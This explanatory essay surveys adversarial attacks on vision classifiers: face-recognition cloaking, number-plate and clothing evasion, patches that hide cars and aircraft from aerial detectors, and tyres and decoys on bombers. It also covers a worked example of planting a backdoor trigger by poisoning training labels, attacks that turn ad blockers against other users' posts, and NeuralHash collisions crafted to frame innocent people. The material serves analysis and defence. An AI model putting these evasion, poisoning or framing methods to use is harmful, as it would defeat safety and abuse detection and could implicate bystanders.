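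"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" showed in practice that later models could nullify the protection of cloaked pictures collected earlier. A company also doesn't have to wait for those models, because anyone can run a public cloaking program on their own photographs, use the results to train a model that resists the cloak, and learn to detect cloaked pictures.

Temporary protection from cloaking can still be worth having, as long as users understand that it is temporary. A stalker with a cheap search tool may give up today, and he is unlikely to keep an archive and wait for better software. But someone who posts pictures only because she trusts the cloak may end up worse off than without it. Cloaking also can't alter photographs that the user doesn't control, such as a friend's holiday pictures or the custody photographs that often make up police galleries. A protester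 who has cloaked every selfie may still be in one of those galleries.

### Number plates and face coverings

A number-plate reader finds the plate in a picture, reads its characters and looks them up in a list. An attacker needs to spoil only one character. If the software reads each of seven characters correctly 99% of the time, it gets the whole plate right 93% of the time. Reducing its accuracy on one character to 50% cuts that to 47%. As with faces, this may not be enough to hide the car, because an investigator can search for the other six characters together with the car's colour and make, and other cameras may read the plate correctly. The misread number may also belong to somebody else, who is then fined or visited by the police.

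Koebler mentions artists' shirts printed with nonsense license plates, meant to confuse plate readers. A reader that reads them as real plates would add false entries to its records, much as AdNauseam adds false clicks to a profile.

Drivers, unlike pedestrians, have a legal duty to be identifiable. In Britain, the Vehicle Excise and Registration Act 1994 makes it an offence to drive with a plate that is obscured or hard to read. Florida law goes further, and since October 2025 has made it a crime to buy or possess a device for obscuring a plate. A pattern that misleads only software might leave the plate legible to a police officer, so a law that requires only that people can read the plate may not cover it.

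Pedestrians usually have no general duty to be recognisable, but some places restrict covering the face. A 2010 French law bans it in public places, with exceptions for reasons such as health and work. Germany's federal law on assemblies forbids demonstrators to dress in a way meant to prevent identification, although some states, including Berlin, have their own assembly laws. In England and Wales, police can order people in designated areas to remove items worn mainly to conceal their identity.

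Weckert's shirt doesn't cover the face, so the French ban doesn't seem to apply to it. Rules that depend on purpose are harder to apply to printed spectacles, because the wearer means to prevent identification only by software, and people nearby can still recognize them. The Week reported that Nick Tidball, a co-founder of the clothing company Vollebak, told The Guardian that clothing of this kind could be banned if it proved effective.

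Some laws restrict face recognition itself. The EU's AI Act bars police from using it in real time in public places, except for purposes such as pursuing terrorists and suspects in serious crimes.

### Who may hide?

Researchers describe very similar techniques in very different moral terms. Thys and colleagues imagined intruders sneaking past a security camera behind a piece of cardboard. The team behind the heated T-shirt, several of whom work at a Chinese military institute, presents it as a way to protect ordinary people's privacy. Yan and colleagues discuss hiding military personnel from drones. Sharif mentions people who want to confuse the police and shoppers who want to avoid a merchant's face recognition. He says discreet spectacles would let a wearer plausibly blame any recognition failure on chance, which would help thieves as much as shoppers.

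Those who defend evasion argue from consent, saying that the clothing restores a choice that camera operators should have offered. Rachele Didero, who founded the clothing company Cap_able, points out that people can refuse website cookies but can't opt out of cameras in the street. Weckert objects to software that analyses how people behave. Cameras like those in Berlin can detect somebody lying on the ground, and he fears that police will be sent to homeless people as a result.

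The opposing argument is that a camera meant to find a violent man is useless if he can hide from it. People who dislike a legitimate authority's decision to install it can vote, sue or protest, but if they hide from it, they also help those whom everyone wants caught. Defenders of hiding can reply that the public can't judge a system when police won't name the software. The police can answer that naming it would help people craft patterns against it. Both points are reasonable, and the disagreement still depends on how far people trust the police and the government that directs them. A protester in a country that jails dissidents has a much stronger case for wearing such a pattern than a man avoiding arrest for assault.

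Some ways of evading face recognition can implicate other people. A protester whose face scores below the match threshold implicates nobody, but spectacles that make a network identify the wearer as Carson Daly falsely place Daly at the scene. This difference is much smaller when a gallery search always returns its best candidate, because anyone who avoids being matched to himself is matched to someone else. In Kaznacheev and colleagues' tests, the forehead patch often made an unrelated person the closest match. Someone who wears such a patch to protect his privacy may therefore direct suspicion at another person without knowing who it is.

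Hiding the body from cameras can also harm the wearer. Cars use person detectors too, and a pattern that hides a pedestrian from a surveillance camera might also hide him from a car's camera, depending on the detection model. In Berlin, a shirt that worked might keep the police from disturbing a man sleeping on the ground, but it would also hide him if he had collapsed and needed an ambulance.

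## Misleading the analysis of satellite and aerial images

Yan and colleagues designed their camouflage to hide soldiers from drones. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also use classifiers on aerial and satellite images, partly to choose which ones analysts should open. Someone may mislead such a classifier to hide anything from a car to a fleet of bombers.

### Who uses the classifiers

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses overhead images for the US government. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, says in MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* that computer vision software processes an image before an analyst sees it and helps the analyst choose what to look at. NGA then feeds the analyst's findings back into its AI systems, so a decoy that deceives an analyst could also train the software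 on a wrong label.

*NGA Widens Commercial Access to Satellite Data, AI Analytics* (Jamison, 2026) reports that NGA is buying more data and analysis from private companies. Its Luno programme pays for unclassified analysis of commercial images. NGA's head of commercial operations said that 85% to 90% of the Luno contracts awarded so far use some form of AI (*Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA's Commercial Chief Says*, Defense Daily). Under one of these contracts, the satellite company Maxar detects aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars, and must deliver the results within hours of taking the pictures (Taylor, 2025, *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*).

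The best-known military system is Maven, which began in 2017 as a programme for labelling drone images. The current version, made by the software company Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports and picks out possible targets, such as vehicles and weapons stockpiles. In a March 2026 letter seen by Reuters, Deputy Secretary of War Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a "program of record", which gives it stable, long-term funding, and ordered the Pentagon's AI office to take over its supervision from NGA (Reuters report in Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026). According to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), the Pentagon was also using Maven for logistics, readiness and budgeting by September. Palantir says that people still select and approve the targets, but those people may never consider a vehicle that the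 software missed.

### Few pixels and many passes

*Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (Czaja, Fendley and colleagues, 2018) lists several differences between overhead images and pictures taken on the ground, some of which help the attacker while others make the attack harder.

Most objects cover few pixels in a satellite image, which limits the patterns an attacker can put on them. At a resolution of 30 cm per pixel, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 15 by 6 pixels, and a one-square-metre poster on its roof covers about 11 pixels. The camera blends everything within each 30 cm square into one colour, so finer detail in the poster disappears and the attacker controls the colour of only about 11 pixels. A bomber 50 metres long covers more than 160 pixels from nose to tail, which leaves much more room for a pattern. One satellite image can show more than 11 km of ground,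 far too much to repaint, so a physical attack has to work from a few small areas.

The viewing angle is easier to predict for satellite images than for street cameras. Satellites take most images from almost directly overhead, so an attacker who prepares for that view can ignore most of the angles at which a patterned shirt stops working. Czaja and colleagues point out that steeply slanted images have poorer resolution, so there is less reason to prepare for them.

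Satellites usually return every few days, so a pattern has to mislead the classifier repeatedly. If it has a 90% chance of working on each pass, and the passes are independent, its chance of working on ten in a row is 35%. It also has to keep working as crops ripen, snow falls and shadows move. Analysts may also compare ordinary pictures with radar or infrared images. Green paint that matches grass in a colour photograph may reflect infrared differently, and the attacker can use only materials that exist. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Vantor Lands NGA Luno B Contract for AI Change Detection*, Vantor (formerly Maxar Intelligence) uses both optical and radar satellites to look for changes in the landscape for the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA).

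### Squares pasted into satellite images

Czaja and colleagues believed theirs was the first study of adversarial examples for satellite images in visible light. They knew the parameters of the classifier they attacked, which gave each scene one of 63 labels, such as "hospital" or "stadium". They chose 66 places with at least eight clear pictures each, taken on different passes, and used only pictures the classifier had labelled correctly. They pasted a square of coloured tiles into the middle of each picture, computed to make the classifier label the scene as a crop field, hospital, office building or park. Each tile represented half a metre of ground, so the largest square, 100 tiles wide, would have covered an area 50 metres by 50 metres.

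When the researchers computed the square from one picture of a place, they got the label they wanted 12% to 19% of the time, depending on the square's size. With four pictures, the rate rose to between 31% and 53%. When any wrong label counted as a success, the largest square succeeded 67% of the time.

These rates apparently cover every picture of a place, including those used to compute the square. In a series of eight pictures, a square that always worked on the four used to compute it and never on the others would score 50%, so the results don't show how well a pattern would work on pictures taken later. One square made the classifier label a helipad as an office building but failed on a very similar picture of the same helipad. Czaja and colleagues also report no test with a plain square, so some of the errors may come from covering the middle of the scene. All the squares existed only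 in altered image files.

### Printed patterns seen from a drone

Most later researchers also altered image files rather than physical objects. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) says that most existing research on attacking classifiers of overhead images is digital, and *CBA* (2023) calls physical attacks on aerial detectors "somewhat scarce".

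Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, did print their patterns. They trained YOLOv3, a later version of the detector that Thys and colleagues attacked, to find cars from above. Then they designed a poster for a car's roof, 119 by 84 cm, and a set of three strips to lay on the ground around the car. The strips required no change to the car itself. The researchers knew the detector's parameters and optimised each pattern on several hundred pictures of the place where they would use it. They filmed a side street from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. About 5,800 frames of video showed the patterns on or around three cars.

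The table shows the average drop in the detector's score for the cars. The measure for printed patterns differs slightly from the one for altered files because the researchers could not film exactly the same scene with and without a pattern.

| Scene and pattern | Crafted pattern, altered files | Random pattern, altered files | Crafted pattern, printed and filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, on the roof | 71% | 29% | 66% to 80% |
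| Street, around the car | 81% | 22% | 25% and 57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 88% | 51% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

The strips worked best when added digitally to the images, but on a real street they worked worse than the roof poster. Small errors in laying out the strips may explain this, because strips on the ground don't move with the car as a roof poster does.

A lower score helps the attacker only if it falls below the threshold. A car that starts at 0.9 has to lose more than 44% of its score to drop below 0.5. If all the cars had started at 0.9, nine of the 11 averages behind the last column would have ended below 0.5. The other two were both for the white car, whose score fell by only 25%. Random patterns did about as well or better in the altered files, and Du and colleagues did not film any, so crafting the patterns may have added nothing in those two cases.

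Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital part of Du and colleagues' study. The crafted roof pattern cut the detector's average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, from 56% to 6%, and a random pattern cut it to 20%. Patterns crafted with simulated rain, fog and snow left the detector even less accurate, at 4% for the roof pattern. Woo and Lee still conclude that simulating weather doesn't help, because the detector's average scores fell by less. But an attacker who wants the detector to miss cars would care more about accuracy than about average scores. Woo and Lee's physical results are the figures that Du and colleagues had already published, so they don't add a second physical test.

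Du and colleagues' cameras were also far closer to the cars than a satellite would be, so their results apply best to a low-flying drone, which records many more pixels per car.

### Fog that exists only in the file

In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (April 2026), Zhuang, Xie and colleagues tried to disguise an attack as fog. They generated the fog with a technique that computer artists use for smoke and clouds, then adjusted its pattern in 20 gradient steps to make a classifier mislabel the scene. The fog is dense, supplying 60% of each pixel's value, with the original picture supplying the rest. Ordinary simulated fog of that density reduced accuracy by less than a tenth for most of the classifiers, so the attack's effect came mainly from the fog's computed pattern.

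Zhuang and colleagues used three networks to craft the fog and tested it on five others. On a public collection of about 31,000 images, it changed the label 84% of the time, compared with 76% for the best older method. On a smaller collection, the rates were 52% and 51%. Heavy JPEG compression cut the fog's success rate from over 95% to 30% on one of the three networks used to craft it.

The fog that the paper calls physically plausible is plausible only in appearance. Nobody can arrange real fog over a runway in a computed pattern, so the attacker would have to alter the image file after the satellite took the picture and before the classifier received it. Someone with that access could replace the whole picture with an old one of an empty runway. An analyst who noticed the fog could also wait for an image from the satellite's next pass.

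### Tyres on Russian bombers

In 2023, satellite images showed car or truck tyres laid across bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* counted at least five Tu-95s and three Tu-160s with tyres on top, and argued that the tyres were probably meant to confuse missiles. Ukraine had just adapted its Neptune missile to hit targets on land, and a Ukrainian official said that the missile searches for its target with an infrared camera and a stored picture. Such missiles generally abort the attack if they can't find a match. Tyres would break up the bomber's outline in infrared and make a match less likely.

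The timing supports this theory, because no tyres had appeared after earlier drone attacks on the base. However, Neptune's claimed range was only about 250 miles, so it would have needed changes to reach Engels-2. Others suggested that the tyres gave some physical protection against drones. The War Zone admitted that another purpose was possible and that nobody knew how well the tyres worked.

A year later, in September 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public discussion of AI that if a plane pictured from above has tyres on its wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presented this as confirmation of its theory. But Moore's quoted words don't mention Russia, missiles or anybody's purpose.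 She was talking about models that look for aircraft in overhead pictures, whereas a missile compares an infrared view with a stored image as it approaches. She may well have had the Russian bombers in mind, and tyres may confuse both kinds of program, but the press has only inferred what Russia intended.

She gave no test results in the quoted remarks either, and neither article cites an attack in which tyres saved an aircraft. Her claim is still believable. Random patterns lowered the detector's scores in Du and colleagues' digital tests, so a covering can cause misses even if its pattern wasn't calculated to do so. A detector may also have been trained on thousands of bare wings but none covered in black rings.

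The tyres did not fool people. Journalists recognised and counted the bombers in commercial satellite images. The disguise could work against a missile, which has no human analyst checking its target, or against a classifier that screens out images before an analyst sees them. But ground crews have to remove the tyres before each flight, and a small drone strike could set them alight.

### Silhouettes, decoys and slow retraining

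Tyres are meant to cause a false negative. Russia has also painted the outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, most likely to cause false positives that draw missiles, according to The War Zone. A submarine silhouette with a fake tower has appeared at a naval base. If missiles were aimed at random among eight real bombers and eight indistinguishable painted ones, about half would hit bare tarmac.

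An intelligence agency has more ways to check whether a bomber is real. A painted outline has no height and casts no shadow, and radar would show flat ground. The outline also stays in the same place on every pass, while real bombers leave and return. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said of inflatable fighters that a convincing decoy also has to imitate the normal activity around an aircraft, or the enemy's algorithms will reject it.

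A classifier can learn to recognise tyres if it is trained on enough labelled pictures of them. Tyres might then make a bomber easier to find, because few other things have rows of them on top. Moore's main complaint was that retraining takes too long. If it takes six months, she said, the adversary can put something else on the wings the next day. She wanted the models' users to be able to label new images and retrain the models themselves.

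Suppose the adversary changes the disguise every T days and retraining the classifier takes R days. The classifier is then trained on the current disguise (T − R)/T of the time, or never if R is greater than T. If the disguise changes every 30 days, a team that retrains in a week has an up-to-date classifier 77% of the time, and a team that needs 180 days never has one. This calculation assumes that somebody notices each change on the first day. It also overstates the adversary's advantage if a model that has learned several disguises gets better at recognising new ones.

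### A trigger planted in advance

The attacks described so far in this section were on classifiers that worked as their makers intended. An attacker with access to the training data or the model can instead plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen mark (the trigger).

Suppose a company trains an aircraft detector on 20,000 pictures, and a dishonest employee adds 200 more of aircraft with a white square on the left wing, each labelled "no aircraft". The detector learns the usual signs of an aircraft, but also learns that the square outweighs them. An ordinary bomber might get a log-odds score of +2, which means an 88% probability of being an aircraft. If the square subtracts 6, the score drops to −4 and the probability to 2%. The buyer tests the detector on 5,000 normal pictures, none with the square, and it performs as advertised.

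The small number of pixels in overhead images is less of an obstacle to a backdoor attack. A computed pattern may depend on detail that the satellite can't record, but the person who plants a backdoor can choose a plain mark, such as a white square on an aircraft's wing. At a resolution of 30 cm, a square 3 metres wide covers 100 pixels. The person who paints it doesn't need to calculate anything or know how the rest of the detector works.

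The trigger has to be rare, or ordinary objects will set it off and expose it. The attacker also has to plant it before knowing exactly when it will be useful. The trigger works only on models trained on the altered data, so an analyst with a radar image or another company's detector may still find the bomber.

Agencies can acquire a backdoor with data they collect, labels they pay for or a model they buy. Developers often adapt a model that somebody else has trained, as Du and colleagues did, and a backdoor in the original may survive the adaptation. Maxar's work for NGA involves several companies. Maxar combines its own images with Satellogic's, Enabled Intelligence helps to validate the models and Striveworks supplies the AI platform. An attacker could try to tamper with the work at any of these companies, though nothing in the announcement suggests that anybody has. Moore's proposal to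 let more people label images and retrain models would speed up the response to tyres, but it would also give a dishonest insider more opportunities to plant a backdoor. Tests on ordinary images won't reveal the trigger, so the US intelligence research programme TrojAI has looked for other ways to detect backdoors.

### Does secrecy protect an agency?

An agency can argue that its enemies can't craft an input that fools a classifier they have never seen. Most published attacks on classifiers of overhead images are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the classifier's internals, according to *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024). Their success rates therefore depend on knowledge that a foreign army would have to steal.

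Trial and error is also almost useless without feedback, and the agency wouldn't tell an army the results of its tests. Kaznacheev and colleagues needed at least 10,000 queries to design their forehead patch. If an army tested a new pattern on its runway every time a satellite passed, once every three days, 10,000 trials would take 82 years.

The army could still practise on a model of its own and rely on the attack transferring to the agency's classifier. Zhuang and colleagues' results seem to support this, but all eight of their networks learned from the same public collections. An agency that trains on its own pictures and labels may have a classifier that differs from the army's model much more than those networks differed from one another. How well Yan and colleagues' camouflage transferred depended heavily on which detector they had practised on, and an army that can't see the agency's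 results would not know whether it had chosen a good one.

Practicing on a public classifier works better if the agency's classifier resembles it. Du and colleagues defend their white-box assumption partly by saying that a target may use a known open-source detector, or that an attacker may obtain a detector and reverse-engineer it. If an agency adapts a public model, its enemies can download that model too, though they still lack whatever the agency added.

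Contractors weaken secrecy further. Thirteen companies won places on Luno B, one part of NGA's programme. If each had a 2% chance per year of losing a model to a spy or hacker (an invented figure), the chance of at least one loss in five years would be 73%. A thief would learn about only one company's model, though, and a pattern that works against it may fail against another's. Companies such as Vantor also have commercial customers. If they sell those customers similar detection services, an adversary could test its disguises by buying an analysis of its own air base through a front company and checking whether the disguised bombers appear in it.

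Keeping a detector secret protects least against the cheapest methods and the most carefully prepared ones. People can guess that it looks for an aircraft's wings, and cover them with tyres, without having a copy of it. Someone who has planted a backdoor in the model already knows the trigger, and secrecy prevents outside researchers from looking for that trigger.

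## Making a classifier block or accuse the wrong target

The painted bombers at Engels-2 are crafted false positives, apparently meant to make an enemy flag something that isn't an aircraft. Others harm a bystander. Where a classifier determines what gets deleted or who gets reported, someone who can make it flag an innocent item may be able to get another person's post removed or have that person investigated for a crime.

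### Recognising an ad by its looks

Most ad blockers use filter lists, maintained by volunteers, that identify ads by their web addresses and the surrounding page code. Website publishers and the ad networks that fill their advertising space can get past a list by changing that code. Facebook repeatedly scrambled the code behind the word "Sponsored" so that the blocker uBlock couldn't find it, while readers still saw the same word.

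A perceptual ad blocker judges the page's appearance instead. Supporters hoped this would end the contest, because regulators require ads to be recognisable and many carry the standard AdChoices logo. In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) argued that perceptual blocking would only move the contest to the image classifier. They split the blocker's work into stages and looked for attacks on each.

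| Stage | What the blocker does | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Learns from labelled pages, some of them supplied by users | Submit misleading examples or plant a backdoor |
| Dividing the page | Picks out images or frames, or takes one screenshot | Break a logo into fragments, or add so many dummy images that the blocker can't keep up |
| Classifying | Scores each piece | Make an ad score low or a harmless item score high |
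| Acting | Removes what it has flagged, and may follow a link to check | Have it remove somebody else's content or open an address of the attacker's choice |

Ad blockers differ most in how they divide the page. Ad-Highlighter, a research tool, looks for the AdChoices logo in one image at a time. Percival, which its developers built into the Chromium browser, classifies separate frames of the page. Sentinel, a project by the makers of Adblock Plus, gave a screenshot of a whole Facebook page to the object detector YOLOv3. Du and colleagues later trained the same detector to find cars from above.

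Tramèr and colleagues considered four possible attackers. A publisher can change anything on its page except the contents of the ad frames. An ad network controls those frames but doesn't know what will surround them on thousands of pages. Both want to keep their readers, so the researchers assumed they would obey advertising law and avoid harming users. Advertisers are less predictable, and some have used ad networks to spread malicious software. The fourth group, content creators, includes anybody who can post on a site such as Facebook, even if they have nothing to do with advertising.

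### Attacks on seven classifiers

The researchers tested seven classifiers on material from ten popular news sites, first unaltered and then with changes to the ads, the logos or the rest of the page.

| Classifier | What it looks for | Harmless items flagged | Ads or logos missed | Success rate of attacks meant to cause misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hash | AdChoices logo | 3 of 824 | 3 of 41 | 100% |
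| SIFT, which matches edges and corners | Logo with its text | 2 of 824 | 0 of 17 | 100% |
| Text recognition | The word "AdChoices" | 0 of 824 | 1 of 17 | 100% |
| YOLOv3, trained on frames | Logo within a frame | 0 of 20 | 5 of 29 | 100% |
| An earlier team's ad-recognition network | Any ad in a frame | 0 of 20 | 21 of 39 | 100% |
| Percival's network | Large ads in frames | 2 of 7 | 3 of 33 | 100% |
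| YOLOv3, trained on screenshots | Ads anywhere on the page | 2 in 20 screenshots | 6 of 30 | 95% to 100% |

Changing each pixel by two to four of its 255 brightness levels was enough to mislead the three classifiers that looked at frames. The screenshot classifier was harder to attack because no single party controls the whole picture. The researchers handled this by averaging over many possible surroundings, much as others do for cameras. They used 200 screenshots of news sites to craft a nearly transparent pattern that a publisher could lay over its page to hide ads from the classifier. The pattern hid every ad in 20 test screenshots from other sites.

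The test sets were small, and the attackers knew every parameter. Adblock Plus had not released Sentinel, so the team trained its own substitute. The members who built it did not communicate with those who attacked it, which kept them from making it an easy target, but nobody tested the attack on Sentinel itself. The researchers did confirm that altered images misled Percival's network inside the browser its developers had modified.

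Tramèr and colleagues also offered ad blocking as an answer to Gilmer and colleagues, who had looked for and not found a convincing case in which a real attacker needs to make an invisible change. An ad network can't swap in different ads until one gets past the blocker, because it has to show the ad that the advertiser paid for, and it doesn't want readers to notice any damage. This is a good answer for blockers that work from the finished page, but Facebook could leave the picture unchanged and still evade a blocker that works from the page code.

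### Bait for ad blockers

A publisher may also want an ad blocker to block a harmless item, because this false positive shows that the visitor uses a blocker. The publisher puts the item on the page as bait, and a script checks whether it has disappeared. Research cited by Tramèr and colleagues found that about 30% of the 10,000 most visited websites used fake ads this way against list-based blockers. A site that detects a blocker may ask the visitor to switch it off, or may refuse to show them the page.

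Content meant to trigger a perceptual ad blocker by mistake has to look like an ad to the classifier but be barely noticeable to readers. The researchers crafted a small page footer that made the screenshot classifier raise false alarms on 19 of 20 test pages. A less conspicuous pattern in the BBC's page header worked on every BBC page they tested.

Average hashing was the easiest to mislead. It shrinks a picture to a fixed size and records whether each pixel is brighter than the average. A very faint copy of a logo has the same pattern of lighter and darker areas as the logo, so a rectangle that looks blank to a reader can get the same hash.

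Facebook has used a simpler version on its own site. It hid ad labels inside ordinary users' posts, so that a blocker searching for the labels would remove posts by people's friends. Tramèr and colleagues describe this as a deliberate attempt to break the site for people with ad blockers. Facebook only had to know which words the blocker searched for, and didn't need gradients.

### One user's post removes another's

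A malicious user could similarly target one person. In the researchers' example, Jerry posts a crafted picture on Facebook next to a harmless post by Tom. The blocker draws its "ad" box around Tom's post and hides the post from all its users.

This works because the detector uses the entire screenshot to decide where each box belongs. That usually makes it faster and more accurate, but the pixels in Jerry's picture then also affect the score of Tom's post. Facebook would not let Jerry delete the post, and browsers normally prevent material from one source from altering material from another. But an ad blocker has permission to change any part of any page, and Jerry can use that permission by misleading the blocker, without breaking into anything.

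The researchers demonstrated this on their substitute for Sentinel and give no success rate. Jerry would also have to get his picture onto the same screen as Tom's post, which Facebook's ordering of posts may prevent. But the problem would affect any detector that judges a whole page at once, because its boxes don't follow the boundaries between different people's content.

Ad-Highlighter could also be tricked into clicking links. To check whether a post was an ad, it clicked the "Sponsored" link to see if it led to Facebook's advertising policy. The researchers posted a link to their own page titled "Sponsored", and Ad-Highlighter clicked on it. The attack failed only because Facebook routes clicks through a checking page, and Ad-Highlighter couldn't follow the redirect. Otherwise, any Facebook user could have made strangers' browsers open a page of the user's choice, much as Xing and colleagues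 did to add false visits to people's profiles.

### Is the blocker bound to lose?

Tramèr and colleagues think that these attacks are more than an opening move that better blockers will answer. They give several reasons why the blocker starts at a disadvantage:

1. The blocker runs on its users' computers, so its opponents can download it and study the classifier. Hiding the code would still leave them able to attack by trial and error or to copy the model through repeated queries.
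2. Opponents craft their changes in advance, on digital images that no printer or camera will blur. The blocker has to decide while the page loads, on an ordinary computer.
3. Both kinds of error hurt the blocker. A false negative shows an ad, while a false positive damages the page or gives the user away.
4. One pattern can work on many pages, so an opponent doesn't have to start again for every ad.
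5. Retraining the classifier costs much more than crafting a new attack, and the defences known at the time either failed against improved attacks or assumed a more restricted attacker.

The third premise means that detecting tampering isn't enough, because a blocker could always recognize a tampered item and still not know whether it was an ad. If the blocker removed everything suspicious, publishers could tamper with their news photographs and use them as bait. If it left everything suspicious alone, ad networks could tamper with their ads to get them past the blocker.

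The fourth premise is weaker. Tramèr and colleagues found it hard to craft one change that would work for all ads on all websites, so they settled for one that worked for ads on the BBC's website. Volunteers could also easily collect a widely used pattern, and a blocker could easily learn to recognize it, though the pattern's makers could then replace it.

They add that combining a classifier with a filter list leaves the blocker open to attacks on both, but this depends on the attacker's aim. If the blocker removes whatever either method flags, combining them makes false positives easier to cause, because bait has to mislead only one method, and false negatives harder, because an ad has to get past both.

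The predicted contest between publishers and ad-blocking classifiers has hardly begun, because popular blockers such as uBlock Origin and Adblock Plus still rely mainly on filter lists. In Chrome, the blocker now generally supplies the rules and the browser does the blocking. Publishers have little reason to craft images against classifiers that few of their readers use, so the absence of such attacks doesn't show that the argument was wrong.

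### Matching known pictures

The average hash in Ad-Highlighter is a simple perceptual hash, a short code that stays the same or nearly the same when a picture changes slightly. A cryptographic hash, by contrast, changes completely if one pixel changes. Companies use perceptual hashes to recognise known pictures of child sexual abuse without storing the pictures on every machine that checks for them. The best-known perceptual hashes are Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ.

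Each code is a string of ones and zeros. A program compares a new picture with a known one by counting the positions where their codes differ, and the pictures match if the count is within a set limit. Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021) found in *It's Not What It Looks Like* that security researchers mostly allow 10% to 40% of the positions to differ.

The choice of limit within that range greatly affects how often unrelated pictures match by chance. Suppose a code has 64 positions, and the codes of two unrelated pictures agree or differ at each position as if by coin toss. With a limit of 10%, or six differing positions, about 4.5 pairs in a trillion would match. With a limit of 40%, or 25 positions, about one pair in 20 would. Real codes are less random than coin tosses, so the true rates could be higher. *Double Down on Defense*, a study of several hashes, reports that NeuralHash, discussed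 below, matched no unrelated pictures, while a hash called C-PDQ matched all of them in the configuration tested (*Double Down on Defense* (2026)).

Hao and colleagues tested how deliberate changes to pictures affect reverse image search, which people use to check rumours by finding other copies of a picture on the web. For example, after somebody added the word "Communist" to a campaign sign in a photograph of the American politician Stacey Abrams, a search on the edited picture still led to the original. The researchers altered pictures so that they looked much the same to people but had very different hashes, which are codes computed from the images. They had no access to the search engines' software, so they developed the alterations using a hashing algorithm of their own.

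On TinEye and Microsoft's Bing, every attack removed all the relevant results from the first page. On Google, 64% of the attacks succeeded, and unrelated pictures made up 66% of the results. On Yandex, the attacks mainly raised the share of unrelated results, to 90%. An attack designed to lose the right match can also produce wrong ones, because the altered picture's new code may be close to those of other pictures. These results are for search engines, where loose matches are acceptable, and don't measure how well abuse scanning works.

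### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs against a list of known abuse pictures before uploading them to iCloud. The check used a hash function called NeuralHash and counted pictures as a match only if their hashes were identical.

NeuralHash uses a neural network to turn a picture into a feature vector, as face recognition does. It then converts the vector into a code, in which each position records which side of a fixed plane the vector is on. Similar pictures have nearby vectors, which fall on the same side of nearly every plane. The code has 96 positions, compared with 256 for PDQ, according to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024).

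With 96 positions there are about 8 × 10²⁸ possible codes. If NeuralHash spread pictures evenly among them, a collection of a million different pictures would have only about one chance in 160 quadrillion of containing two with the same code. Yet *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) recounts that people soon found such pairs, called collisions, among unaltered public images. NeuralHash therefore doesn't spread pictures evenly, and it could hardly do so, since its purpose is to give pictures that look alike similar codes.

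Crafted collisions appeared within weeks of the announcement. Somebody had extracted the network from Apple's software and published its parameters, so anyone could compute gradients. An unrelated picture's code typically differs from a target code at about half of the 96 positions, and small changes to the picture can push its vector across one plane after another until the codes agree. The weakness should not have surprised Apple, because Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer had published such attacks on other hashes nine months before the announcement, in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020).

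Struppek and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, tested NeuralHash more systematically. They altered pictures to produce the same hash as an unrelated target picture, and succeeded with about 90% of those they tried. They could also alter pictures to escape a match. They warned that an attacker could use forced matches to frame innocent people, including political opponents.

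### Would Apple's safeguards have worked?

Apple replied that a single match would never lead to an accusation. It could not see anything until an account had about 30 matches. It would then check the matched pictures with a second, different hash on its own servers, and an employee would look at small copies of any that still matched. Apple would close the account and report its owner only after that review.

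The threshold of 30 protects very well against accidental matches. Suppose one innocent picture in a million matches by chance and each of 100 million users has 20,000 pictures. About two million users would have at least one false match, but the chance that any user had 30 would be practically zero. This assumes that the errors are independent, but thirty shots of the same scene, taken in a burst, might all falsely match for the same reason.

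The threshold is a much weaker protection against an attacker, who causes false matches deliberately. Someone with a copy of the hash can check each crafted picture and keep only those that match, so the threshold means making 30 pictures instead of one. The attacker also has to get them into the victim's photo library, which may be easier than it sounds because some messaging apps can save incoming pictures automatically.

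The attacker would also need a code from the secret list, which Apple's design kept unreadable on the phone. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) notes that an attacker needs access to the stored codes to create a false match. Somebody who already had illegal pictures could work out their codes, but few people with a political grudge would commit a serious crime to get them. A person willing to handle illegal pictures could also plant real ones, which would defeat every safeguard because the matches would be correct. The advantage of crafted pictures is that they look harmless to the victim, who has no reason to delete them.

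The second hash is a bigger obstacle, since an attacker could not practise on software that never left Apple's servers. If a picture crafted against NeuralHash had a 5% chance of also matching under the second hash, only one or two of the 30 would be left. This protection depends largely on secrecy, though. PhotoDNA was secret until somebody leaked it, and researchers then published attacks on it, including targeted collisions, according to *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024). The same researchers also forced collisions in PDQ. The errors of two methods may also overlap. Some of the logos that Tramèr and colleagues crafted against either text recognition or SIFT misled both.

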